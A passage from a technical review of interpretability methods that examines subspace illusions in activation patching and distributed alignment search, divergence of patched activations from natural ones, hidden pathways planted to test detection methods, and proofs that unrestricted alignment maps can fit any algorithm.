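Changes at right angles to the output weights (0, 2, 1) don't affect the output. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an inert part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and an active part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying the third number from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives an output of 5. Copying only along the active part gives 1.8, which is a loss of four fifths of the effect, so the good direction is illusory by this standard.

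The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the active part at its shorter length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example rescaling removes it. The patched state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.

In the toy network, however, the check can't distinguish the good direction from the mixture (1, 1, 0)/√2, with or without rescaling. The weights respond to only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so the active part of every direction lies along that line. With rescaling, the mixture also passes the check. Without rescaling, the mixture's active part gives an output of 2.6, which looks better than the good direction's 1.8. The check is more informative in GPT-2 small's MLP, where W responds to 768 dimensions.

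Wu and colleagues also argue, more generally, that a representation the model really uses will usually have some inert part. Activations vary along certain directions, and there is no reason to expect these to exclude everything that the later weights cancel out. This is a good objection to treating a large inert part as proof of an illusion.

### The objection about axes

The labels "inert", "dormant" and "carries the input" also depend on how one chooses to describe the hidden state. Wu and colleagues rotate the toy network's axes so that the supposedly illusory direction becomes the first coordinate. The hidden state is then (x/√2, −x/√2, x), with output weights √2, √2 and 1, and the output is

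x − x + x = x

The network behaves as before, but it now seems to contain three active signals, two of which cancel. Patching the first coordinate from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, which looks like an ordinary successful swap of a variable the network computes.

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded this in 2023. They call the distinction between the three kinds of direction "artificial" in the toy network and give a rotation that completely reverses their roles. After the rotation, the "illusory" direction is the only one that carries the input to the output. The other two are inert and dormant, and the original third number is a mixture of them.

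Makelov and colleagues defend the distinction in real models by appealing to the model's components. Patching the whole layer-8 MLP has almost no effect on the task, and no rotation within the MLP changes that. The illusory direction would look like the normal route only if one mixed the MLP's hidden values with the residual stream that bypasses them. They think this mixing would give worse explanations, because attention heads and MLP layers tend to do different jobs. They acknowledge that their argument assumes these components are meaningful units.

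### The objections to the experiments

Wu and colleagues also question whether the IOI result could mislead a careful researcher. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets about 92% of the original prompts right. In their earlier work on how Alpaca compares prices, they had found swap accuracies of around 85% even in demanding tests. They would therefore have read 4.2% as a failure to find a representation.

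They distrust the logit measure because a large percentage change can be trivial. If the model gives one name a probability of 0.505 and the other 0.495, a patch that moves the first to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the model's answer. The warning is fair, but it doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, where the original logit difference averaged about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. A 46.7% reduction leaves about 1.8, or odds of roughly 6 to 1.

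The flip rate has a weakness too. Several components usually share a task, so changing one may not flip the answer. Wu and colleagues found this themselves when they trained directions in the individual attention heads of layer 8. No head reached a swap accuracy above about 0%, not even head 8.6, an S-inhibition head. If 4.2% shows that the MLP carries no position signal, 0% would show the same for head 8.6, which other experiments have found to be important.

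Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Such a direction might only make the model return the source's answer, whatever the base prompt asks. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could do this and that few would work for any other fact. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what DAS finds with proper training and test sets. This criticism doesn't affect the algebra connecting patches to edits, since an edit is usually meant to change a single fact.

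### What is settled and what is disputed

The two groups agree on the main experimental facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they measured swap accuracies of 70% for the residual-stream direction and 4% for the MLP direction, close to the original results. Both groups think the layer-8 MLP contributes little or nothing to the position signal, and that mixtures of inert and active directions are common in MLP layers. They also agree that a successful swap doesn't identify a unique correct direction, since swaps along two different directions work perfectly in the toy network.

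Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues disagree about how to describe such a direction. Makelov and colleagues hold that the MLP has no role in the task until the patch opens a new route through it. The alternative view is that the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Wu and colleagues say they would regard a well-supported example as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

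Patching the MLP can't distinguish between these descriptions, because they represent the same activations in different coordinates. Makelov and colleagues therefore rely on plausibility. Researchers have seen whole components oppose each other, as the negative name movers do, but it would be surprising if strong signals cancelled almost exactly in every MLP layer between two communicating components. The best argument for Makelov and colleagues' view is the experiment with random weights. If an untrained layer contains an equally effective direction, finding one in a trained layer is poor evidence that training put it there. The direction's existence is still a fact about the network's geometry, as Wu and colleagues maintain, but it doesn't explain how the model learned to do the task.

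The disagreement has narrowed somewhat. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to patching subspaces.

### Later tests

The most extensive later test is *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). They trained DAS directions across the residual streams of six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, on 78 tasks. Each site was one word or phrase at one layer, and they patched its last token. On separate test prompts, they compared the effect of patching the trained direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same site. They measured both as a share of the total effect, which is the change in the logit difference from replacing the entire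 prompt.

The single direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,630 sites, copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other site in the same layer. DAS still found a direction that significantly changed the output at 4,300 of these sites. The median of these changes was 4% of the total effect, though one in ten was above 43%.

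Patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the rest of the activation moves the output back. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching orthogonal directions add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. The sum is exact for the toy network in its rotated axes, where moving from 1 to 5 along the three coordinates changes the output by 4, −4 and 4, for a total of 4.

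Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the usual DAS training objective, which keeps rewarding a direction for making the source's answer more likely even after the direction's effect exceeds that of the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the whole activation's effect. They also tested the final residual stream at the last token, where copying the whole activation must reproduce the total effect exactly. There, directions trained with the usual objective typically produced between 1.6 and 3 times the total effect, depending on the model, while directions trained to match the total effect came within a median of 3% of it.

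The 4,300 sites may not all be illusions, because copying two sites at once could miss a signal that the model spreads over three or more. The extra effects also arose partly in a different way from those in the MLP. Holding attention weights at their original values removed about three quarters of the summed effect at these sites, which suggests that many of the directions work by making later heads attend more to the patched word.

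Makelov and colleagues recommended searching for directions in the residual stream, because everything a token passes to later layers has to go through it, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found their excess effects there. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the recommendation and adds a second precaution. It divides the activation into subspaces that share as little information as possible, without training them to change the output. It should therefore avoid the toy network's illusory direction, whose value is completely predictable from the direction that cancels it. The second precaution probably matters more, given Tanyel and Ayvaz's results. In their experiments, patching a direction calculated from the average difference between two classes of prompt, with no training on the output, had nearly the same effect as patching the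 whole activation at most sites.

They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation beside that of patching any trained direction. This comparison would have exposed the MLP direction in the IOI test, where patching the whole activation has an effect of −8% and patching the direction has an effect of 46.7%. It would not expose the illusory direction in the toy network, because patching that direction has exactly the same effect as copying the whole hidden state. It would also flag the residual-stream direction in the IOI test, whose effect is 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream, even though that direction has the best independent support of any in the dispute.

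## Patched states the model never reaches on its own

In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the misleading patch worked by setting to 2 a value that is 0 on every input. Ordinary patches can also create a state that no input would produce, because they combine part of one run with the rest of another. The model's response to such a state may reveal little about how it handles ordinary inputs.

### How mixing two runs creates a new state

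A model's natural distribution is the set of activations it produces on ordinary inputs without intervention. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and always lies on a circle of radius r around zero. Copying the second coordinate from the state (0, r) into the state (r, 0) gives (r, r), whose distance from zero is √(r² + r²) = r√2. Each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, but the patched state is about 41% farther from zero than any natural state.

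Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, proved that patches are guaranteed to produce natural states only if the natural states include every combination of the values that the coordinates take separately. Each value in such a combination occurs in some natural state, so an experimenter could build the combination by starting from a state with the right first coordinate and copying in the others one at a time from other states. If every patch of a natural state produces another natural state, the finished combination must be natural too. If the natural states also form a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points, then the set must be a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

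Real activations are unlikely to fill a box, because their coordinates are correlated. DAS rotates the coordinates before swapping them, so the rotated coordinates would have to be free to take any combination of values for every patch to stay within the natural states. The theorem shows only that some patch leaves those states, not that most patches do or that leaving them matters. Copying a whole activation avoids the problem at the patched site, since the vector comes from a real run, but the activations at the other tokens still come from a different run.

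### How far common methods diverge

Grant and colleagues measured the divergence that three common methods cause:

- mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct;
- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them, in the same model;
- Boundless DAS, on the price-comparison task that Wu and colleagues used.

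The main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to form another. For all three methods, patched activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. This was true even of mean-difference patching, which usually changes the model's behaviour as intended.

Some experiments push activations much further than these, multiplying features by as much as 15. The direction of the push also matters if natural activations lie along a curve, because a straight line between two points on the curve leaves it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes moving a model's activations so that it would predict numbers from a different distribution. Moving the activations in a straight line tended to produce predictions that didn't match the target distribution, while moving them along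 the curve kept the predictions much closer to the target.

### When divergence is harmless

A patched state's divergence from natural states has no effect if later layers cancel it out. Suppose the next layer has two outputs, with weights (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to its input changes those outputs by 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0, so the rest of the model receives the same values as before, even if the new input is unlike any natural one.

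Grant and colleagues also describe a harmless case that is less obvious. Suppose a model stores two variables, a and b, and later layers respond only to whether b is positive. On ordinary inputs, b is about 1 when a is low and about 3 when a is high. Patching b = 1 into a run where a is high creates a pair of values that never occurs naturally, but b is still positive, so the output doesn't change. This patch is a fair test of the hypothesis that the model uses the sign of b.

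### Hidden pathways

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the output once a patch switches it on. They build a small network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network adds up the three units' outputs and outputs "class A" if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural states.

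To turn class B into class A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes. The table shows each unit's activation.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

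The patch changes the answer to "class A" in both cases, so an experimenter who looked only at the answers would report complete success. But in one case the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is zero on every natural input.

Grant and colleagues confirm this by moving the patched state to the nearest point on the line between the two natural class A states. Unit 3 switches off and the answer returns to class B. This check is too strict in their own example, because it would also reject the patch that worked through unit 1, which class A ordinarily uses. Both patched states move to the midpoint of the line, where the network's total is zero even though both ends of the line belong to class A.

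A patch can also have effects that the experimenter doesn't see. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, class C, which depends on unit 3 and on a signal from the context. On natural inputs, a context signal of 0.9 would never make the network choose C, but after the patch switches on unit 3, any signal above 0.75 does. An experimenter who tested the patch only in contexts with weaker signals would miss this effect, and nobody can test every context.

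Grant and colleagues also construct a case in which two signals normally cancel and the patch changes only one of them. Wu and colleagues offered this as an alternative description of the subspace illusion, but Grant and colleagues think such cancelling pairs are unlikely in practical models.

### Why the harm depends on the claim

The patch through unit 3 shows that the network contains a pathway that can produce the answer "class A". That may be enough for someone who wants to control the network, but interpretability researchers usually want to know how the network recognises class A, which the patch doesn't show. In the slides for their conference talk, Grant and colleagues describe this as the difference between finding *a* pathway that does something and finding *the* pathway that does it.

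Whether a patch misleads researchers also depends on the level of detail they study. A patch that changes two neurons in opposite ways, leaving their sum unchanged, doesn't affect conclusions about a layer's total output, but it could mislead someone studying what each neuron does.

### A training penalty for unnatural patches

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by changing how DAS trains its rotation. The hypothesised algorithm specifies which values its variables should have after a swap. The researchers average the recorded activations from ordinary inputs on which the variables have those values, which gives the counterfactual latent vector. Training then penalises the distance between the patched activation and this vector, counting only the coordinates that the rotation assigns to the algorithm's variables.

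One test of the penalty used a small network that sorts artificial activations into ten classes. Training with the penalty instead of the usual objective lowered the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.043 to 0.024, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed almost the same (97.7% with the penalty, 98.1% with the usual objective). Rotations trained with the penalty also worked better on classes absent from training and spaced differently.

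This shows that a rotation can often be made more natural without giving up much, at least in a simple setting. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. Its target is also an average, which may not be a natural state, just as the average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle rather than on it. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to tell which divergences are pernicious.

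### Planting pathways in language models

Researchers can't easily check such a method on an ordinary model, because they don't know which patches succeed for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) got around this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase like "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

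A planted unit sits in an MLP layer two or four layers after the patched one. It measures the layer's input x along a direction u and computes

a = max(0, u · x − b)

where b is slightly above the highest value of u · x on any of the benchmark's prompts. If that highest value is 3.0 and the margin is 0.2, then b is 3.2 and the unit stays at zero on every prompt. A patch that pushes the value to 3.7 gives the unit an activation of 0.5, which changes the output.

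Each modified model has 24 planted units. Half of them respond to directions along which natural inputs vary a great deal, so a patch can trigger them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The other half respond to directions along which natural inputs barely vary. Liu and Chen built four kinds of pathway, which differ in what the units do when they switch on:

- **Silent:** the new units change the model's output directly.
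- **Hijack:** they add to the activation of one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- **Distributed:** they spread the same addition over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** they spread it over 128 existing neurons, but no neuron may leave the range it has on natural prompts. As with the point (r, r) in the circle example, each value is ordinary and only the combination is new.

Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off, so they score every patch once with them on and once with them off. Suppose a patch is meant to change "he" to "she", and the logit difference in favour of "she" is 4 with the pathways on and −1 with them off. The patch appears to succeed only because of the pathways, so Liu and Chen label it a wrong-mechanism success. They use a looser label, pathway-dominated, when the pathways supply more than half of the logit difference. If the difference fell from 4 to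 1, the patch would still work without the pathways, but it would be pathway-dominated because they supplied three quarters of the effect.

They ran 1,405,500 interventions in total, including whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS. They exaggerated many of these, for example by multiplying a mean difference by up to 5, to produce a wide range of divergence.

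### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

The obvious warning sign is a patched activation that is far from any natural one. Liu and Chen tested several measures of this distance, including the distance to the nearest natural activation and the local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural activations.

They compared these with a test of their own, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, which looks at what happens after the patch:

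1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer.
2. Apply the patch and note the answer.
3. Apply the patch again, but clamp each later neuron to its natural range for that answer. Clamp one layer at a time, so that each layer receives the clamped results of the layers before it.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears, and divide by the median size of the logit difference on ordinary prompts.

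If the logit difference in favour of "she" is 6 in the patched model and 1 in the clamped model, and the typical natural logit difference is 4, the score is (6 − 1) / 4 = 1.25. The test doesn't need the labels, so researchers can also run it on unmodified models.

Liu and Chen judged each measure by how well it separates wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.8 means a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one 80% of the time. Each cell gives the range over the four models and two tasks. The last column shows a version that first moves each later layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to similar natural activations.

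| Pathway | Local-PCA distance at the patch | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distance to the nearest natural activation did no better than the local-PCA distance. On the gender task, both distances were below chance for every model and every kind of pathway, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can be enough for a planted pathway to change the answer, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

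Clamping did far better on the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but partly because of how those pathways are defined. A silent unit's natural range is zero, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines the label. The in-range pathways are a more informative test, because no neuron leaves its range and clamping has little to correct. In the in-range row, GPT-2 small scored 0.94 on subject-verb agreement, while the three larger models scored between 0.39 and 0.70. Projection helped on most of the in-range tests, but on the gender task it reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

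The exact figures are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and some scores changed by up to 0.21.

### Consequences for other safeguards

Grant and colleagues had proposed their own test for pernicious divergence. It takes the part of a patched activation that lies off the local surface of natural ones and adds that part to many natural activations. If any output changes, the divergence counts as harmful. In Liu and Chen's experiments, this test scored from 0.23 to 0.87 on wrong-mechanism successes. It did better in a small artificial network, where it wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless divergences at the threshold that caught 90% of the pernicious ones. Distance measures wrongly flagged at least 93%, and clamping flagged none.

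*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score the answers of other models, already relies on distance. It flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, is greater than 2. It then labels the flagged patch pernicious if the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the prompts. Nearly every patch that flips an answer will pass that second threshold, so for successful patches the label depends mostly on distance. Liu and Chen's scores for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, with no consistent pattern across models and tasks.

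A more sophisticated approach is to learn what natural activations look like. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, to move altered activations back towards natural ones. This should prevent much of the damage caused by pushing an activation too far. However, it corrects only the activation at the patched site, and an activation that looks natural there can still be inconsistent with the rest of the run.

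### DAS finds the planted pathways

The usual DAS objective doesn't reward using the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models and measured how many of its successes were pathway-dominated, with ranges covering the silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

| Model | Gender | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
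| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, nearly all the apparent successes came from pathways the models never use on the benchmark's prompts. Liu and Chen attribute the lower figures for agreement in GPT-2 small to a stronger natural signal, which leaves less need for DAS to find a substitute. DAS also relied much less on in-range pathways, which supplied most of the effect in 6% to 25% of its successes on the gender task.

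They then prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 main directions of variation at the patched site. If those directions contain the whole natural signal, this restricted DAS should fail. In GPT-2 small, it still succeeded on 12% to 26% of the gender examples when the model had silent, hijack or distributed pathways, and all of these successes were pathway-dominated. The test is more ambiguous for agreement in the Pythia models, where in most cases at least half of the successes were not pathway-dominated. The natural signal there probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

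Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers fixed much of the problem in GPT-2 small. For ordinary DAS on the gender task, the penalty cut the share of successes that depended mainly on silent, hijack or distributed pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less with restricted DAS, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on those pathways. It can steer DAS toward the natural mechanism when that mechanism is available, but in restricted DAS the experimenter has excluded it.

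### Looking for the same sign in unmodified models

Liu and Chen next ran the clamping test on models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. For ordinary patches and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, and none were suspicious in Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen averaged over all the patched sites in their main experiment.

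Restricted DAS gave more varied results. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks when the experimenters excluded only the largest direction of variation and the original DAS direction, and none of these successes was suspicious. So even after the most obvious direction is excluded, another can work without relying on neurons outside their natural range. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' argument that a natural signal may extend over many directions.

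In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 restricted successes on agreement (about 32%) were suspicious with one direction of variation excluded, and 47 of 155 were with four excluded. On the gender task, the corresponding counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of them came from patches at the last token in layer 20. Clamping only the normally silent neurons didn't have the same effect, so these cases involved neurons that are active on ordinary prompts but went outside their usual range. Whole-activation patches at the same place produced no suspicious successes.

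These are the best candidates so far for naturally occurring cases of this kind, where a patch succeeds through the wrong mechanism, but Liu and Chen can't confirm them. They have no switch to turn off a natural pathway, and later layers may respond to the clamping itself, which would make the patch seem to depend more on unusual activity than it does.

The low figures elsewhere are also not very reassuring. Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways, where they knew the right answer. It flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. A model could therefore contain many hidden in-range pathways and still pass.

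The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, and in the two largest models it covers only every second layer. Liu and Chen say it doesn't cover pathways through attention or at other tokens. This is a serious gap because many of the DAS directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied seem to have worked by changing attention.

### Steering vectors far larger than natural changes

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) provides a case of large divergence that doesn't depend on planted units. The paper studies function vectors. Researchers make a function vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating words into Spanish. Adding the vector to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model do the task.

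Shih and colleagues tested whether the function vector recreates the activation that the model normally has when it does the task. They used prompts whose examples were shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish word for "cat". They compared three changes at the last token: adding the vector at full strength, adding it scaled to the size of the natural difference between the shuffled and correct prompts, and copying in the whole activation from the correct prompt at the same layer. They scored each as a share of the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one.

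| Change at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. The ordinary patch failed, which suggests that little usable task information has reached the last token by that layer, so the function vector can't be working by restoring that information there.

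Size alone doesn't explain the effect. In Llama, other vectors of the same size did almost nothing or made the answer worse. In Qwen, however, three of the four comparison vectors worked at least as well as the intended one, including the function vector of a different task. Researchers therefore can't infer that a representation is natural just because adding a vector produces the right behaviour. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so their result can't be used to estimate how often successful steering is unnatural.

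### What planted pathways can show about natural ones

Planted pathways are more useful for showing that a test fails than for showing that it works. If local-PCA distance can't identify pathways that researchers deliberately put in a model, there is little reason to trust it on pathways that arose in training. Clamping's success on planted pathways is weaker evidence that it works on natural ones, because Liu and Chen designed three of their four kinds of pathway to push neurons outside their natural ranges, which natural pathways may not do.

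The share of DAS successes that used planted pathways also can't be applied to ordinary models, because Liu and Chen made the pathways strong. A patch that exceeded a unit's threshold by one natural standard deviation would move the logit difference by about 3. Their experiment shows that DAS will exploit such a pathway if one exists and is easier to use than the natural mechanism. Only experiments on unmodified models can show how often training produces one.

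Another approach tests whether later computation uses the patched value correctly. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, including a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the activation at the token reporting this bit so that it encoded the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. If the model uses the activation as its record of the state, it should apply the next move to the changed value. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same dimension. When they kept the change and replaced the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match.

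The planted pathways that push towards a fixed answer should fail a test like this, because they would push the same way whatever the next move was. The test also doesn't require the patched activation to look natural. But Shih and colleagues could run it only because they had trained the model on a task with known rules, and nobody has written down the rules for most of what a language model does.

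## Proofs and random-network controls on how many explanations fit

Even when a patch leaves a model in a natural state and works through the model's own mechanism, the result can fit more than one explanation. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine its value uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They fixed one behaviour and one set of tests, then checked whether only one explanation passed.

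### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for a complete search because nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

Some researchers first find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification (IOI). Méloux and colleagues therefore followed the same order with the XOR network. They tested every circuit to see whether it computed XOR by itself, then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate so that the gates' values agreed with one another on every input.

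Other researchers write down an algorithm first and then search the network for its variables, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). For this approach, Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and tried every group of neurons as the site of each variable. They scored each match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Both approaches gave more than one answer. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several consistent interpretations. Both candidate algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, each at more than one place in the network.

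In an even smaller network, one neuron can be read in two ways. Suppose the inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and the network computes h = a + b and k = max(0, a + b − 1). It outputs "true" if h − 2k is positive. In the first reading, h records whether *at least one* input is true, k records whether both are, and the last step combines the two. In the second, h records whether *exactly one* input is true, which is already the answer, and the last step only passes it on. Both readings match the network on all four input pairs.

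A swap distinguishes the two readings. With (1, 1) as the base, h = 2 and k = 1. Copying in h = 1 from (1, 0) makes the network compute 1 − 2 = −1 and output "false". The first reading predicts this, because k still encodes that both inputs are true. The second predicts "true". Swaps are therefore a stricter test than consistency on ordinary inputs, but in the XOR network two algorithms still had perfect swap scores.

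XOR is an easy test for an explanation to pass because its four possible inputs give only 16 ordered pairs of base and source, compared with a million for a network that adds three digits. Some of the rival explanations might fail on a richer task. But a language model contains far more circuits and groups of neurons to choose from, and researchers can test only a small fraction of the possible swaps.

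### Two pathways that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses an OR gate to show how several circuits can fit the same behavior. Components A and B both copy the input X, which is 0 or 1. A circuit counts as faithful here if the output stays correct when everything outside it is set to 0.

By this standard, A alone, B alone, and the two together are all perfect circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair, which is the only complete description, and leaves a tie between A and B. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no general preference for simpler or neater explanations can break the tie.

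Setting components to new values does break it. The table shows the output each circuit predicts, treating any component outside the circuit as irrelevant.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. If at least one candidate is exactly right, adding more kinds of experiment can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a real model, it is hard to know which experiments to add, because a redundant pathway may be active only in some contexts.

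### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

More experiments don't help if the method for translating activations into variables is too flexible. In DAS, the alignment map that does this translation is a rotation, but the general definition of causal abstraction allows other reversible functions too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible function is allowed at each layer, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

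1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own neuron, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
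5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition, if one ignores rounding in computer arithmetic. The third condition can fail in theory because some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but this seems rare in practice.

The network that adds three digits shows why the theorem holds. Suppose each of its 1,000 inputs produces a different activation at some layer. We can then define a map from each activation to two coordinates, both equal to the input's digits written as one number. The input (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123), and (4, 5, 9) becomes (459, 459). The first coordinate holds x + y in the sense that anyone who sees 459 can work out that x + y is 9.

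Copying the first coordinate of (4, 5, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives (459, 123). No input produces this pair, so the map's designer can choose which activation the pair translates back into. The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12, so the designer picks an activation from which the rest of the network outputs 12. Doing the same for every mixed pair gives an IIA of 100%.

A researcher who thinks the network adds y and z first can build a different map. Under that hypothesis, the same swap should give 1 + 14 = 15, so the researcher maps (459, 123) to an activation that makes the network output 15. Copying activations directly distinguishes the two hypotheses for this base and source. With a custom map for each, both hypotheses pass the test, because the map does the addition and the network only outputs the result.

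The map must be reversible, so every mixed pair needs an activation that nothing else uses. There are always enough, because uncountably many activations lead to a given output, while there are only countably many inputs and swaps. The fifth condition covers swaps that change nothing, such as when the base and source are the same input. The network's output then stays the same, and the map can't correct it.

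Ordinary DAS uses a rotation, which applies the same linear map to every activation and so can't encode a separate answer for each pair. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it.

### Perfect scores on untrained language models

The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. To see whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network.

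They first repeated the original DAS experiment with a small network that compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, IIA for the variables "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network has combined them by then. IIA was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, so where the network appears to keep its variables depends on the kind of map. The most complex map still achieved an IIA above 80% on an untrained copy of the network.

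They then studied IOI in four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names in a sentence follow the pattern "A and B … A" or "A and B … B". The algorithm answers "B" in the first case and "A" in the second. They intervened at the middle layer.

In models with random weights, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% at every model size. An untrained model can't identify indirect objects, but its middle layer contains the whole sentence in scrambled form. A powerful enough map can extract the names and their pattern from that layer and produce an activation that makes the untrained upper layers output the right name.

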